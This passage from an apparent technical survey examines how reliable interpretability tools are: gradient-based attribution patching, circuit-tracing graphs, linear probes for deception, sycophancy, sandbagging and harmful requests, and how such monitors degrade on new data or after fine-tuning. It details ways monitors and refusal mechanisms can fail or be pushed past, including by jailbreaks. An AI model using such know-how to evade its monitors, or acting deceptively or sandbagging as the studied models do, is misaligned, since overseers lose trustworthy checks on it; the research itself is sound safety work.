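where H is the matrix of second derivatives of y at a. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the remainder by assuming that H changes by at most L₃ times the distance moved. After a fraction t of the path, the curvature along the line has then changed by at most L₃·t·‖δ‖³. Multiplying by 1 − t and integrating from 0 to 1 limits the remainder to L₃·‖δ‖³/6. If δ doubles, the second-order term becomes 4 times as large and the limit on the remainder 8 times.

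L₃ is as hard to know as the curvature limit in the first Taylor example. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ from the curvature at three points on each path. The resulting limit held in 82% of their tests on GPT-2 and 95% on Gemma 2 2B. The limit would always hold with a valid L₃, so some of their estimates of L₃ were too low.

### A saturated component

Gradients are especially misleading where a function has flattened out. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Suppose a model applies a sigmoid to a component's activation x to get the attention weight on a dangerous word in a request. At x = 4 the weight is 0.982 and the slope is only 0.0177.

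If a patch moves x from 4 to −4, the gradient predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0177, or 0.14. The true fall is 0.96, about seven times larger. This component can switch the model's attention to the word almost completely on or off, but its gradient makes it look minor.

A gradient can also overstate an effect. The sigmoid is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 0.25. At that slope, moving x to 4 would raise the weight by 1, but the actual rise is 0.48 because the curve flattens.

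### Early evidence

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared attribution patching's estimates with the true effects of connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The R² was only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded from this that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as important as they are. But a correlation this weak produces a slope of about one half when the two sets of scores are equally spread out, as they were here, so the slope isn't good evidence of a consistent doubling. The largest outliers are better evidence of overestimation. For these, they traced the output between the two activations and found a curve that flattened like the sigmoid from 0 to 4.

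Gradient estimates can be useful for ranking connections even when they get the size of an effect wrong. In two of three tasks, ranking connections by these estimates recovered previously known circuits (the sets of components and connections that carry out a task) better than a slower method based on exact patching.

Syed and colleagues also point out that attribution patching fails completely when the score is the KL divergence from the unpatched model. The divergence is zero at the starting point and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero, and attribution patching would assign no effect to any component.

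Saturated attention is one of two causes that Kramár and colleagues identified for false negatives, which are important components with small estimates. A transformer sets its attention weights by comparing "query" and "key" activations. If only one key changes, its weight follows a sigmoid, which is nearly flat when attention is saturated, so the gradient is small. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key and use the gradient only for later parts of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. In a test on Pythia 12B, it removed many of the false negatives.

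The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

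### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in the gradient's estimate came from how the rest of the network responds to a change. In three model families, the second derivative of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with only the component's own second derivative gave errors above 750%, much worse than no correction.

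A second-order correction adds the term ½·δᵀHδ for the whole network, where δ is the change and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Software can calculate this term without building the huge matrix H by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction δ. In the saturation example, the correction raises the predicted fall from 0.14 to 0.69. A multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at each, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². With five steps, the predicted fall is 0.98, close to the true 0.96.

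Each row of the table covers 50 to 280 prompts. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
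| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Five steps worked very well on the name task for GPT-2 and Llama. For Pythia, a single step overshot and doubled the error, because the changes were too large for a second-order estimate. On factual questions, even five steps left errors of 41% to 57%.

I doubt that curvature explains these remaining errors. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the gradient along the whole path gives the true effect exactly, so both the multi-step correction and a method that sums gradients at many points should approach it. On the factual task for Gemma 2 2B, the summing method used ten points and had an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction. The two approximations agree closely but are still far from the measured effect, so either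 the output changes very abruptly somewhere on the path or the measured effect differs from the estimated one for some other reason.

Another difficulty is that the one-step correction takes two backward passes for each attention head on each prompt, by Zhang and Wang's count. Exact patching takes one forward run for each head, so a researcher with enough compute to correct a head can probably patch it instead.

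They also offer a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient estimate. For Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score did much better once they set aside the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects. It uses the same second-order term as the one-step correction, so anyone who has calculated the score can make the correction without extra computation.

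A GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names had the 7th-largest true effect in the name task, but the uncorrected gradient estimate understated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The known circuit has 20 heads, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have left it out. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

### Using a few exact measurements

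Exact patching of a few components can also reveal errors in the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components with both large and small estimated effects. They add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate, and use the remaining budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. For example, if the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03, so the one extreme error doesn't distort the correction.

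With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma 2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went to patching only the components with the largest estimates. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it was 14% to 18% lower. But adding the same amount to thousands of estimates can't identify an individual component whose importance the gradient doesn't reflect. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

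A second version uses the fact that a component's error often recurs across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues measured errors on some prompts and used them to correct each component's average effect on others. In two Qwen models, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual questions. But in one of the models, it raised the error on the name task by 52%. The errors they measured came mainly from prompts where a component's estimate was large, and probably didn't represent its errors on other prompts.

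*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) tests gradient estimates at 32 internal locations in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, changing several locations at once. For moderate changes, the gradient explained 94% of the variation in the output. For changes 1.6 times as large, it explained only 82%, because saturation made the true effects smaller than predicted. Multiplying all the estimates by a single fitted number raised this to 96%, and fitting that number on only eight measurements still gave about 95%.

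These measurements need to use steps about as large as the intervention the researcher plans to make. Very small steps show little curvature, and dividing a tiny response by a tiny step magnifies noise. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a calibrated estimate that adds up the effects of separate components explained 98% of the variation in a measure of refusal, and including interactions between pairs of components did not detectably improve the estimate. This is encouraging for the changes Erramilli tested, but the same multiplier may not work for larger ones.

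### How far can the change go?

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested gradient estimates at several distances. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and moving the activation along that direction strengthens or weakens the feature. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic.

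For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the median ratio of the measured effect to the gradient estimate was 1.00 in all four models. When the step matched the strongest activation Guo and colleagues had observed for each feature, the estimate still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that distance, for most features, the measured effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size.

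These steering tests are somewhat easier than real use. Guo and colleagues measured each effect by moving the same distance in both directions and taking the average slope, which cancels the second-order term, but someone who steers a model usually moves it in only one direction. If the output were x + ½x², for example, a step from 0 to 1 would raise it by 1.5 and a step from 0 to −1 would lower it by 0.5. The average slope is 1, the same as the gradient at zero, although the gradient's estimate is wrong by 0.5 in each direction.

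Their tests of removing a feature entirely don't have this problem. Among removals that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change 91% to 97% of the time. A straight-line fit between the feature's activation and the output was right only 17% to 35% of the time, partly because it used only the last token and often predicted no change. Gradient estimates are therefore much better than correlations for choosing which features to change, though they become unreliable for large changes.

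### Circuit tracing

Attribution patching scores each component separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, instead maps how a model's internal features influence one another on a particular prompt. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated ideas. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute that approximates the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret.

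Swapping this substitute into the model produces the replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which left out the easiest predictions. This isn't accurate enough to stand in for the original, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They make three changes:

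1. They fix the attention patterns at the values from the original model's run on that prompt. An attention layer then moves information between tokens in fixed proportions, which is a linear operation.
2. They fix the numbers by which the model divides its activations to keep them at a standard scale (the normalization denominators). Dividing by a fixed number is also linear.
3. They add the difference between each MLP's true output and the substitute's approximation.

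With these changes, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus contributions from the prompt's tokens and the added differences. If one feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 on another, it contributes 1.5, and doubling its activation doubles the contribution. The only remaining nonlinearity is a threshold that determines whether a feature becomes active. In the original model, changing a feature's activation could also alter the attention patterns and the normalization, so doubling the activation might not double the contribution.

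The graph shows the added differences as error nodes. These influence later features, but the graph can't show where they came from. Usually enough features remain to trace part of the computation, but sometimes the error nodes hide nearly all of it. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. Attackers often write unusual prompts like this, and the substitute is likely to approximate the model poorly on them.

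### How perturbation tests check the graph

With error terms included, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. The error terms guarantee this match, so it doesn't show whether the graph describes the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and compare the results with the graph's predictions.

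Researchers removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted influence. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

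These tests also held the attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't detect a mistake caused by freezing them. This matters when the model's answer depends heavily on attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "(B) 1945" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to features marking B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

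Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, tested similar graphs for whole conversations, with each feature describing a full turn instead of a single token. In 36,000 interventions on Qwen 2.5 7B, the predicted effect had the right sign almost every time. The correlation between predicted and measured effects weakened as conversations grew from two turns to six, which we would expect if omitted higher-order effects accumulate. They tested only the 40 strongest connections between layers in each graph, so we learn little about important connections that appear weak in the graph.

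They also used a graph to study a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive text. The graph linked the repetition to a feature for jailbreak attempts, and linked that feature to earlier ones for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. They assembled this chain by hand from about 1,300 nodes, and it is best read as a hypothesis about that conversation.

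### What a graph says about other prompts

An attribution graph for one prompt establishes very little about another, because the attention patterns, normalization, active features and error terms can all change. Ameisen and colleagues describe their result as "only offering a locally valid attribution graph". Such a graph can suggest a mechanism to look for on other prompts, but researchers have to build a new graph or run new interventions to find out whether the model uses it there.

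Some connection weights in the replacement model stay the same across prompts. Many of them link features that are never active together, so a large weight may have no effect. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by considering only the features active on such problems. They found understandable connections that held across many sums, but had much less success with the connections between features in general.

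By default, the graph also leaves out inactive features. A feature that triggers harmful behaviour only after a rare phrase would therefore be missing from the graph of every prompt without that phrase. A developer could inspect many such graphs and see no sign of it.

### Why a cleared component may still matter

A developer might use gradient estimates to decide which components to monitor, or which ones an edit can safely change. Relying on these estimates is most dangerous when a behaviour looks secure. Suppose the sigmoid from the saturation example gives the probability of refusing a harmful request. At x = 4 the model refuses 98% of the time. The gradient estimate is that changing x by −8 would lower the refusal rate to 84%, but the actual rate would be 2%. A jailbreak, a steering intervention or further fine-tuning could produce a change much larger than any the developer had tested.

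Two components can also be redundant. Suppose the strength of a refusal is a + b − a·b, where a and b are the activations of two components and both equal 1. Setting either one alone to zero leaves the refusal at full strength, so exact patching shows no effect for either component, and both gradient estimates are also zero. Setting both to zero removes the refusal. Higher-order corrections to the separate estimates wouldn't help, because the effect appears only when both components change.

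Before clearing a component, a developer should therefore patch it exactly, using changes as large as those it may undergo in use, and also patch groups of components together. When there are too many components to test one by one, Kramár and colleagues propose patching random groups of those with low estimates and using the results to put a statistical limit on the effects the estimates may have missed. That limit applies only to the prompts and replacement activations in the test, so the developer would need a new one for an attack that pushes the activations further.

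## Do linear probes and simplified models stay accurate on new data?

Researchers use activation patching and gradient-based estimates to study what happens when an activation changes. A developer who only wants to monitor a model can read its activations with a linear probe, which needs very little computing. But the probe's accuracy is measured on a particular dataset and may not hold on another.

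### How researchers train a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using 306 true statements. Each statement appeared twice as the model's answer, once after a system prompt describing an honest assistant and once after one describing a deceptive assistant. They cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. For each example they recorded the activations at one layer and combined them across words, which gives a list x of 4,096 numbers. The probe's score is

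w·x + b.

Logistic regression fits the weights w and the offset b so that deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low. A simpler method sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank examples backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, although an alarm with a fixed threshold might then go off for every example.

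Three of the five probes scored 1.000 on statements kept out of training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training data leave the probe's weight vector w largely undetermined. About 490 training examples span at most that many of the 4,096 dimensions. Weight along the other 3,600 or so dimensions does not affect the training scores but can change the scores of new examples. Logistic regression normally penalizes large weights, which sets the weight in those dimensions to zero, so the probe ignores any sign of deception that appears only there.

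Even within the dimensions that the training data cover, a probe can rely on the wrong feature. Suppose an activation has two features, where u measures an intention to deceive and v measures a dramatic writing style. In training, every deceptive example has u = 1 and v = 3, and every honest one has u = −1 and v = −3. The scores u, v and u + 3v all separate the classes perfectly. Both training methods choose u + 3v, up to a constant factor, which gives v more weight because the classes are further apart in v.

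Now suppose that after deployment the liars write plainly (u = 1, v = −3) and the honest answers are dramatic (u = −1, v = 3). The probe scores the lies −8 and the honest answers 8, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0. A probe that used only u would still have an AUROC of 1. Many researchers rescale features to the same spread before training. Doing so here would give u and v equal weight, so every new example would score 0 and AUROC would be 0.5.

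### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes to detect high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). The table gives the best AUROC among the five probes on each set.

| Behaviour | Data like the training set | Held-out set | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying | 0.706 |
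| High stakes | 0.996 | Real conversations | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Arithmetic claims | 0.879 |

The best AUROC on the two held-out deception sets combined was 0.722. This mostly reflects performance on Roleplaying, which has 742 examples, compared with 54 in AI Liar.

The two sets define deception differently. In AI Liar, as in the training pairs, the honest and deceptive versions have the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer a lie. In Roleplaying, the background stays the same and the answers differ. Like AI Liar, the arithmetic claims kept the format of their training data, and the sycophancy probes lost less performance on them than the high-stakes probes did on real conversations. A probe for "deception" may therefore work only on lies set up like the ones in its training set.

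Bajwa and Poesio report that a logistic-regression probe from the safety lab Apollo Research scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared with their own result of 0.706. They call scale a plausible explanation for the gap. They also cite a direct comparison in which the same high-stakes probe scored 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916 on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters. That gain is only 0.029, so the gap of more than 0.25 probably has other causes as well. The 0.964 score is good evidence that a probe can transfer to lies told in role-play, but weaker evidence that a larger model is enough to make it transfer.

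### Can one probe cover every kind of deception?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. One probe was trained with the standard instructions, which ask the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Its average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, its AUROC was 0.374, which means it usually gave lies lower deception scores than honest answers.

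They then tried other pairs of instructions, including 23 based on a list of deception types such as bluffing and concealment. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 23 for each dataset raised it to 0.797, and the result for lies under pressure rose to 0.697. Because this choice used the test labels, these scores partly reflect luck, and 0.797 is a ceiling for this set of instructions. In experiments on synthetic data, probes matched in advance to a known type of deception often beat the standard one. A developer worried about one kind of lie can probably do better with a probe matched to it than with a general one.

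Across 2,000 probes, the instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of statements. The dependence on instructions was about as strong in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, where they explained 71.0%.

Probes trained on each test set's own data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers, but the standard probe had learned a direction that captured this information poorly.

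Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a better direction using the original training set. They trained probes on Roleplaying activations from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other deception datasets. They first calculated the principal components of the training activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then searched the first 100 for a small subset on which a Roleplaying probe would transfer.

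When labelled examples from the new datasets guided the search, 8 to 15 components were enough. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports that conceal insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probe's weights still came only from Roleplaying. Keeping the components with the largest weights in a Roleplaying probe gave no improvement, which suggests that the probe had relied most on features peculiar to its training data. In the toy example, a successful search would discard v and keep u.

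A developer usually has no labels from the new setting, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose the components. It read the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely the contrast was to apply elsewhere. The 19 top-rated components gave an AUROC of 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one training set, and the sandbagging probe is still too weak to rely on.

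### Harmful requests and their wording

Spurious features are easier to identify in probes for harmful requests, because researchers can rewrite the requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but caught none of the harmful requests in a new collection. Probes on larger models did not do consistently better.

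Part of this collapse may be due to the threshold for flagging a request. A probe could score new harmful requests above harmless ones and still score them all below the threshold. The rewriting experiments show more clearly that the probes had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When a language model rephrased the harmless versions of two collections, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

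Better training data can weaken this link. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest, a dataset in which harmful and harmless requests share alarming words. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a person and another asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. On types of prompt absent from their training data, the probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 across four base models, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.728.

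On another collection, OR-Bench, the same probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. A developer who moves a probe to new data therefore has to set its threshold again, even if the probe still ranks requests usefully.

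### Simplified models

Researchers also interpret models by replacing a complicated part with a simpler one, as in circuit tracing. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such replacements still match the original on new data. They trained small transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. They simplified the second attention layer by projecting its query and key activations onto a few directions, chosen to preserve most of the activations' variation across 1,000 training strings.

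With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would underestimate how well the original generalizes.

Another simplification caused the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the attention layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket instead of several. This version matched the original on familiar and new patterns. But on strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so it would make the original look more reliable than it is.

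The first mistake happens because a feature that varies little across the training data can still decide the answer on harder examples. The simplified activations kept whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original model used on unfamiliar strings. Yoo and Skapars found a similar problem with probes, which did much worse on insider-trading reports and sandbagging when they used the components with the most variance than when they used components chosen for transfer.

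Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of gap in slightly larger models trained on Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but no less well on Java with deeper nesting. The gap was largest when they simplified an attention head that seems to help copy earlier words. The simplified model's predictions then matched the original's for 75% of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in another language. All of these models were small, and fitting the simplification to more varied data might reduce the gap.

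### When the model keeps training

Fine-tuning a model changes its activations, so a probe that monitors the model could fail even on its own training examples. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, then retested the probes without retraining them after twelve kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantized model in 54%. AUROC was below 0.70 in about one in seven cases after fine-tuning.

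The effect also depended on what the probe was for. The table combines all the updates, and its third column gives the median change in the share of positive examples the probe catches when the threshold allows a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe | Median change in AUROC | Change in share caught (points) | Cases losing at least 0.05 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.089 | −6.7 | 57% |
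| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 | 36% |
| High stakes | −0.014 | −11.7 | 21% |
| Refusal (XSTest) | −0.005 | −3.3 | 8% |

The high-stakes probe's AUROC barely changed, but the probe caught far fewer cases at a threshold strict enough for everyday use. A developer who checked only AUROC would miss this drop.

Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal instead of erasing it. Duan could often repair the old probe without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case could count as repaired after recovering only half of its loss. The personal-information probe did better, returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855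 before the updates.

Longer training can damage probes more. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted on unlabelled examples restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotating the activations corrected only about half of the drift, so training had also stretched or skewed the space.

Yet Tsatsos found that probes stayed accurate after much heavier training than in Duan's study. He took probes from the four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each, a chat model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

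A rotation of this size does only modest harm. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, a 30-degree rotation leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.87. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the reasoning models, probably because some of the rotation was perpendicular to w and so did not affect the score. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) also found that probes trained on base models often worked on the chat versions, even for questions that the chat models refused to answer.

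These results are compatible with Duan's. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, which Duan used for the refusal probe, the most stable of Duan's four probes. Their probes also read different tokens, with Duan's using the last token of a chat-formatted prompt and Tsatsos's averaging the last eight tokens of the request itself.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Fine-tuning had changed the model's judgments, and Laubrock copied internal states between the versions from before and after. From the middle layers on, copying the states at positions after the text transferred the change, but copying those of the text itself did not. A probe that reads the request may therefore stay accurate longer than one that reads the positions where the model prepares its answer, but nobody has tested this directly on Duan's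 probes.

Probes can also use a description of activations that training is less likely to change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each activation with its angles to a fixed set of reference examples. These angles stay the same if training rotates the whole activation space. Their probes stayed more accurate than ordinary ones after refusal training, and often worked on different models. But a probe trained on another model to predict whether a maths solution would be correct scored only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.785.

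In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes between models by rotating one model's activations to match another's. For properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, the probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded chance. For sycophancy, the AUROC of logistic-regression probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the models gave in to users on different prompts. A probe that predicts what a model will do may need new labels whenever training changes the model's behaviour.

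Realignment also can't correct the original probe's errors. A good map reproduces the old probe's scores, including its false alarms on harmless requests that contain alarming words. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot for a new group of users would still need labelled conversations from those users to check whether the realigned probe works for them.

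## Do many small safe steps add up to a large safe one?

If a guarantee holds only near its reference point, developers could keep each update inside the region where it holds, make the updated model the new reference point, and repeat.

Suppose each update can raise the probability of a harmful answer by at most ε, and the original model's probability is h. After N updates, the probability is at most

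h + N·ε.

If h is 0.1% and ε is one percentage point, the limit is 10.1% after ten updates and above 100%, and therefore useless, after a hundred. One way to keep the limit useful is to shrink the permitted changes so that their total stays small. If the first update may add one point and each later one half as much as the last, the total never exceeds two points. But the tenth update could then add only about 0.002 points, so training would almost stop. The other way is to measure h again on the new model, because making that model the reference point doesn't test whether it is safe.

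If each update were guaranteed to leave the model no worse than before, the final model would be no worse than the first, however many updates there were. The trust-region theorem gives this guarantee for the reward, but only with steps too small for practical training.

### A hundred steps of 0.1

Suppose a policy outputs a single number, normally distributed with variance 1. The KL divergence between two such policies with means a and b is (a − b)²/2, so an update that moves the mean by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.005 nats. After 100 updates in the same direction, these divergences add up to 0.5 nats, but the mean has moved by 10, so the divergence between the first and last policies is 10²/2, or 50 nats.

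Suppose an output above 5 is harmful. The original policy, with mean 0, produces about one harmful output in 3.5 million. No single update raises this probability by more than four percentage points, but almost all of the last policy's outputs are harmful.

Repeatedly resetting the reference policy can let small steps add up to a large one. If the reward is x and the penalty coefficient β is 10, the best KL-penalized policy has a mean 0.1 above that of its reference. When each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, a hundred rounds move the mean from 0 to 10. If the original policy remained the reference throughout, the same penalty would keep the mean at 0.1.

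The direction of the steps matters too. In a space with many dimensions, 100 steps of 0.1 in perpendicular directions end only 1 away from the start, and the total divergence is 0.5 nats, the same as the sum of the divergences for each step. But training on one reward tends to keep moving the model in the same direction. This fits the roughly quadratic growth in divergence that Gao and colleagues found without a penalty.

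### Which distances add up

The table compares three measures for the 100 updates in one direction.

| Measure | One update | Sum of 100 updates | First policy to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.005 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Square root of KL | 0.071 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Total variation distance | 0.040 | 3.99 | just under 1 |

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the sum of the distances for each update is always an upper limit on the total distance. After ten updates, this limit is 0.399 and the true distance is 0.383. From the 26th update on, the limit exceeds 1, the largest value the distance can take, so it no longer gives any information.

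The square root of KL adds exactly here because it is proportional to the shift in the mean. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, let the variances change as well. They prove that two small steps of ε₁ and ε₂ nats can produce a total of at most about

ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂),

which is (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². Two steps of 0.001 nats can thus reach 0.0041. For larger steps even the square roots fall short, and two steps of 1 nat can reach 8.14. According to Xiao and colleagues, an earlier method for safe reinforcement learning used a bound twice as loose to extend a one-step guarantee to several steps.

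Language models don't have Gaussian outputs, and for them adding the square roots of the steps' KL divergences can underestimate the total, even when the steps are small. Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer with probability one in a trillion, the next policy does so with probability 0.1%, and the one after that with probability 1%. With the newer policy as the first argument, the divergences for the two steps are 0.020 and 0.014 nats. The divergence between the first and last policies is 0.220 nats, more than six times the sum of the two steps. Adding their square roots and squaring the result gives only 0.067 nats.

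A developer who wants to limit the total change should therefore convert each step to total variation distance first. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 0.000002 nats per update guarantees a total of at most 0.1 over 100 equal updates. Doubling the number of updates cuts the per-update limit to a quarter.

Limits on probability ratios also multiply across steps. If no update raises the probability of any complete response by more than a factor of 1.01, 100 updates raise it by at most a factor of about 2.7. A one-in-a-million event then stays below three in a million, whereas a total variation distance of 0.1 would allow its probability to rise to about 10%.

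### Bounded updates that still overoptimize

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. At regular points in training, they recorded the KL divergence from the starting model and from the previous policy. Some runs had the usual KL penalty. Others had no reference policy and instead rewarded entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible responses. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries.

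The divergence between successive policies stayed bounded in the KL-penalized runs, including those with a weaker penalty that eventually overoptimized. Limiting each update was therefore not enough to prevent overoptimization, which depended on how strongly the penalty held the policy near its fixed starting point.

The runs with an entropy bonus failed differently, because their updates did not stay small. Divergence between successive policies grew during training, even in runs that looked stable early on. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with every entropy bonus tried, even though its learning rate was 20 times lower than one at which the KL penalty kept training stable.

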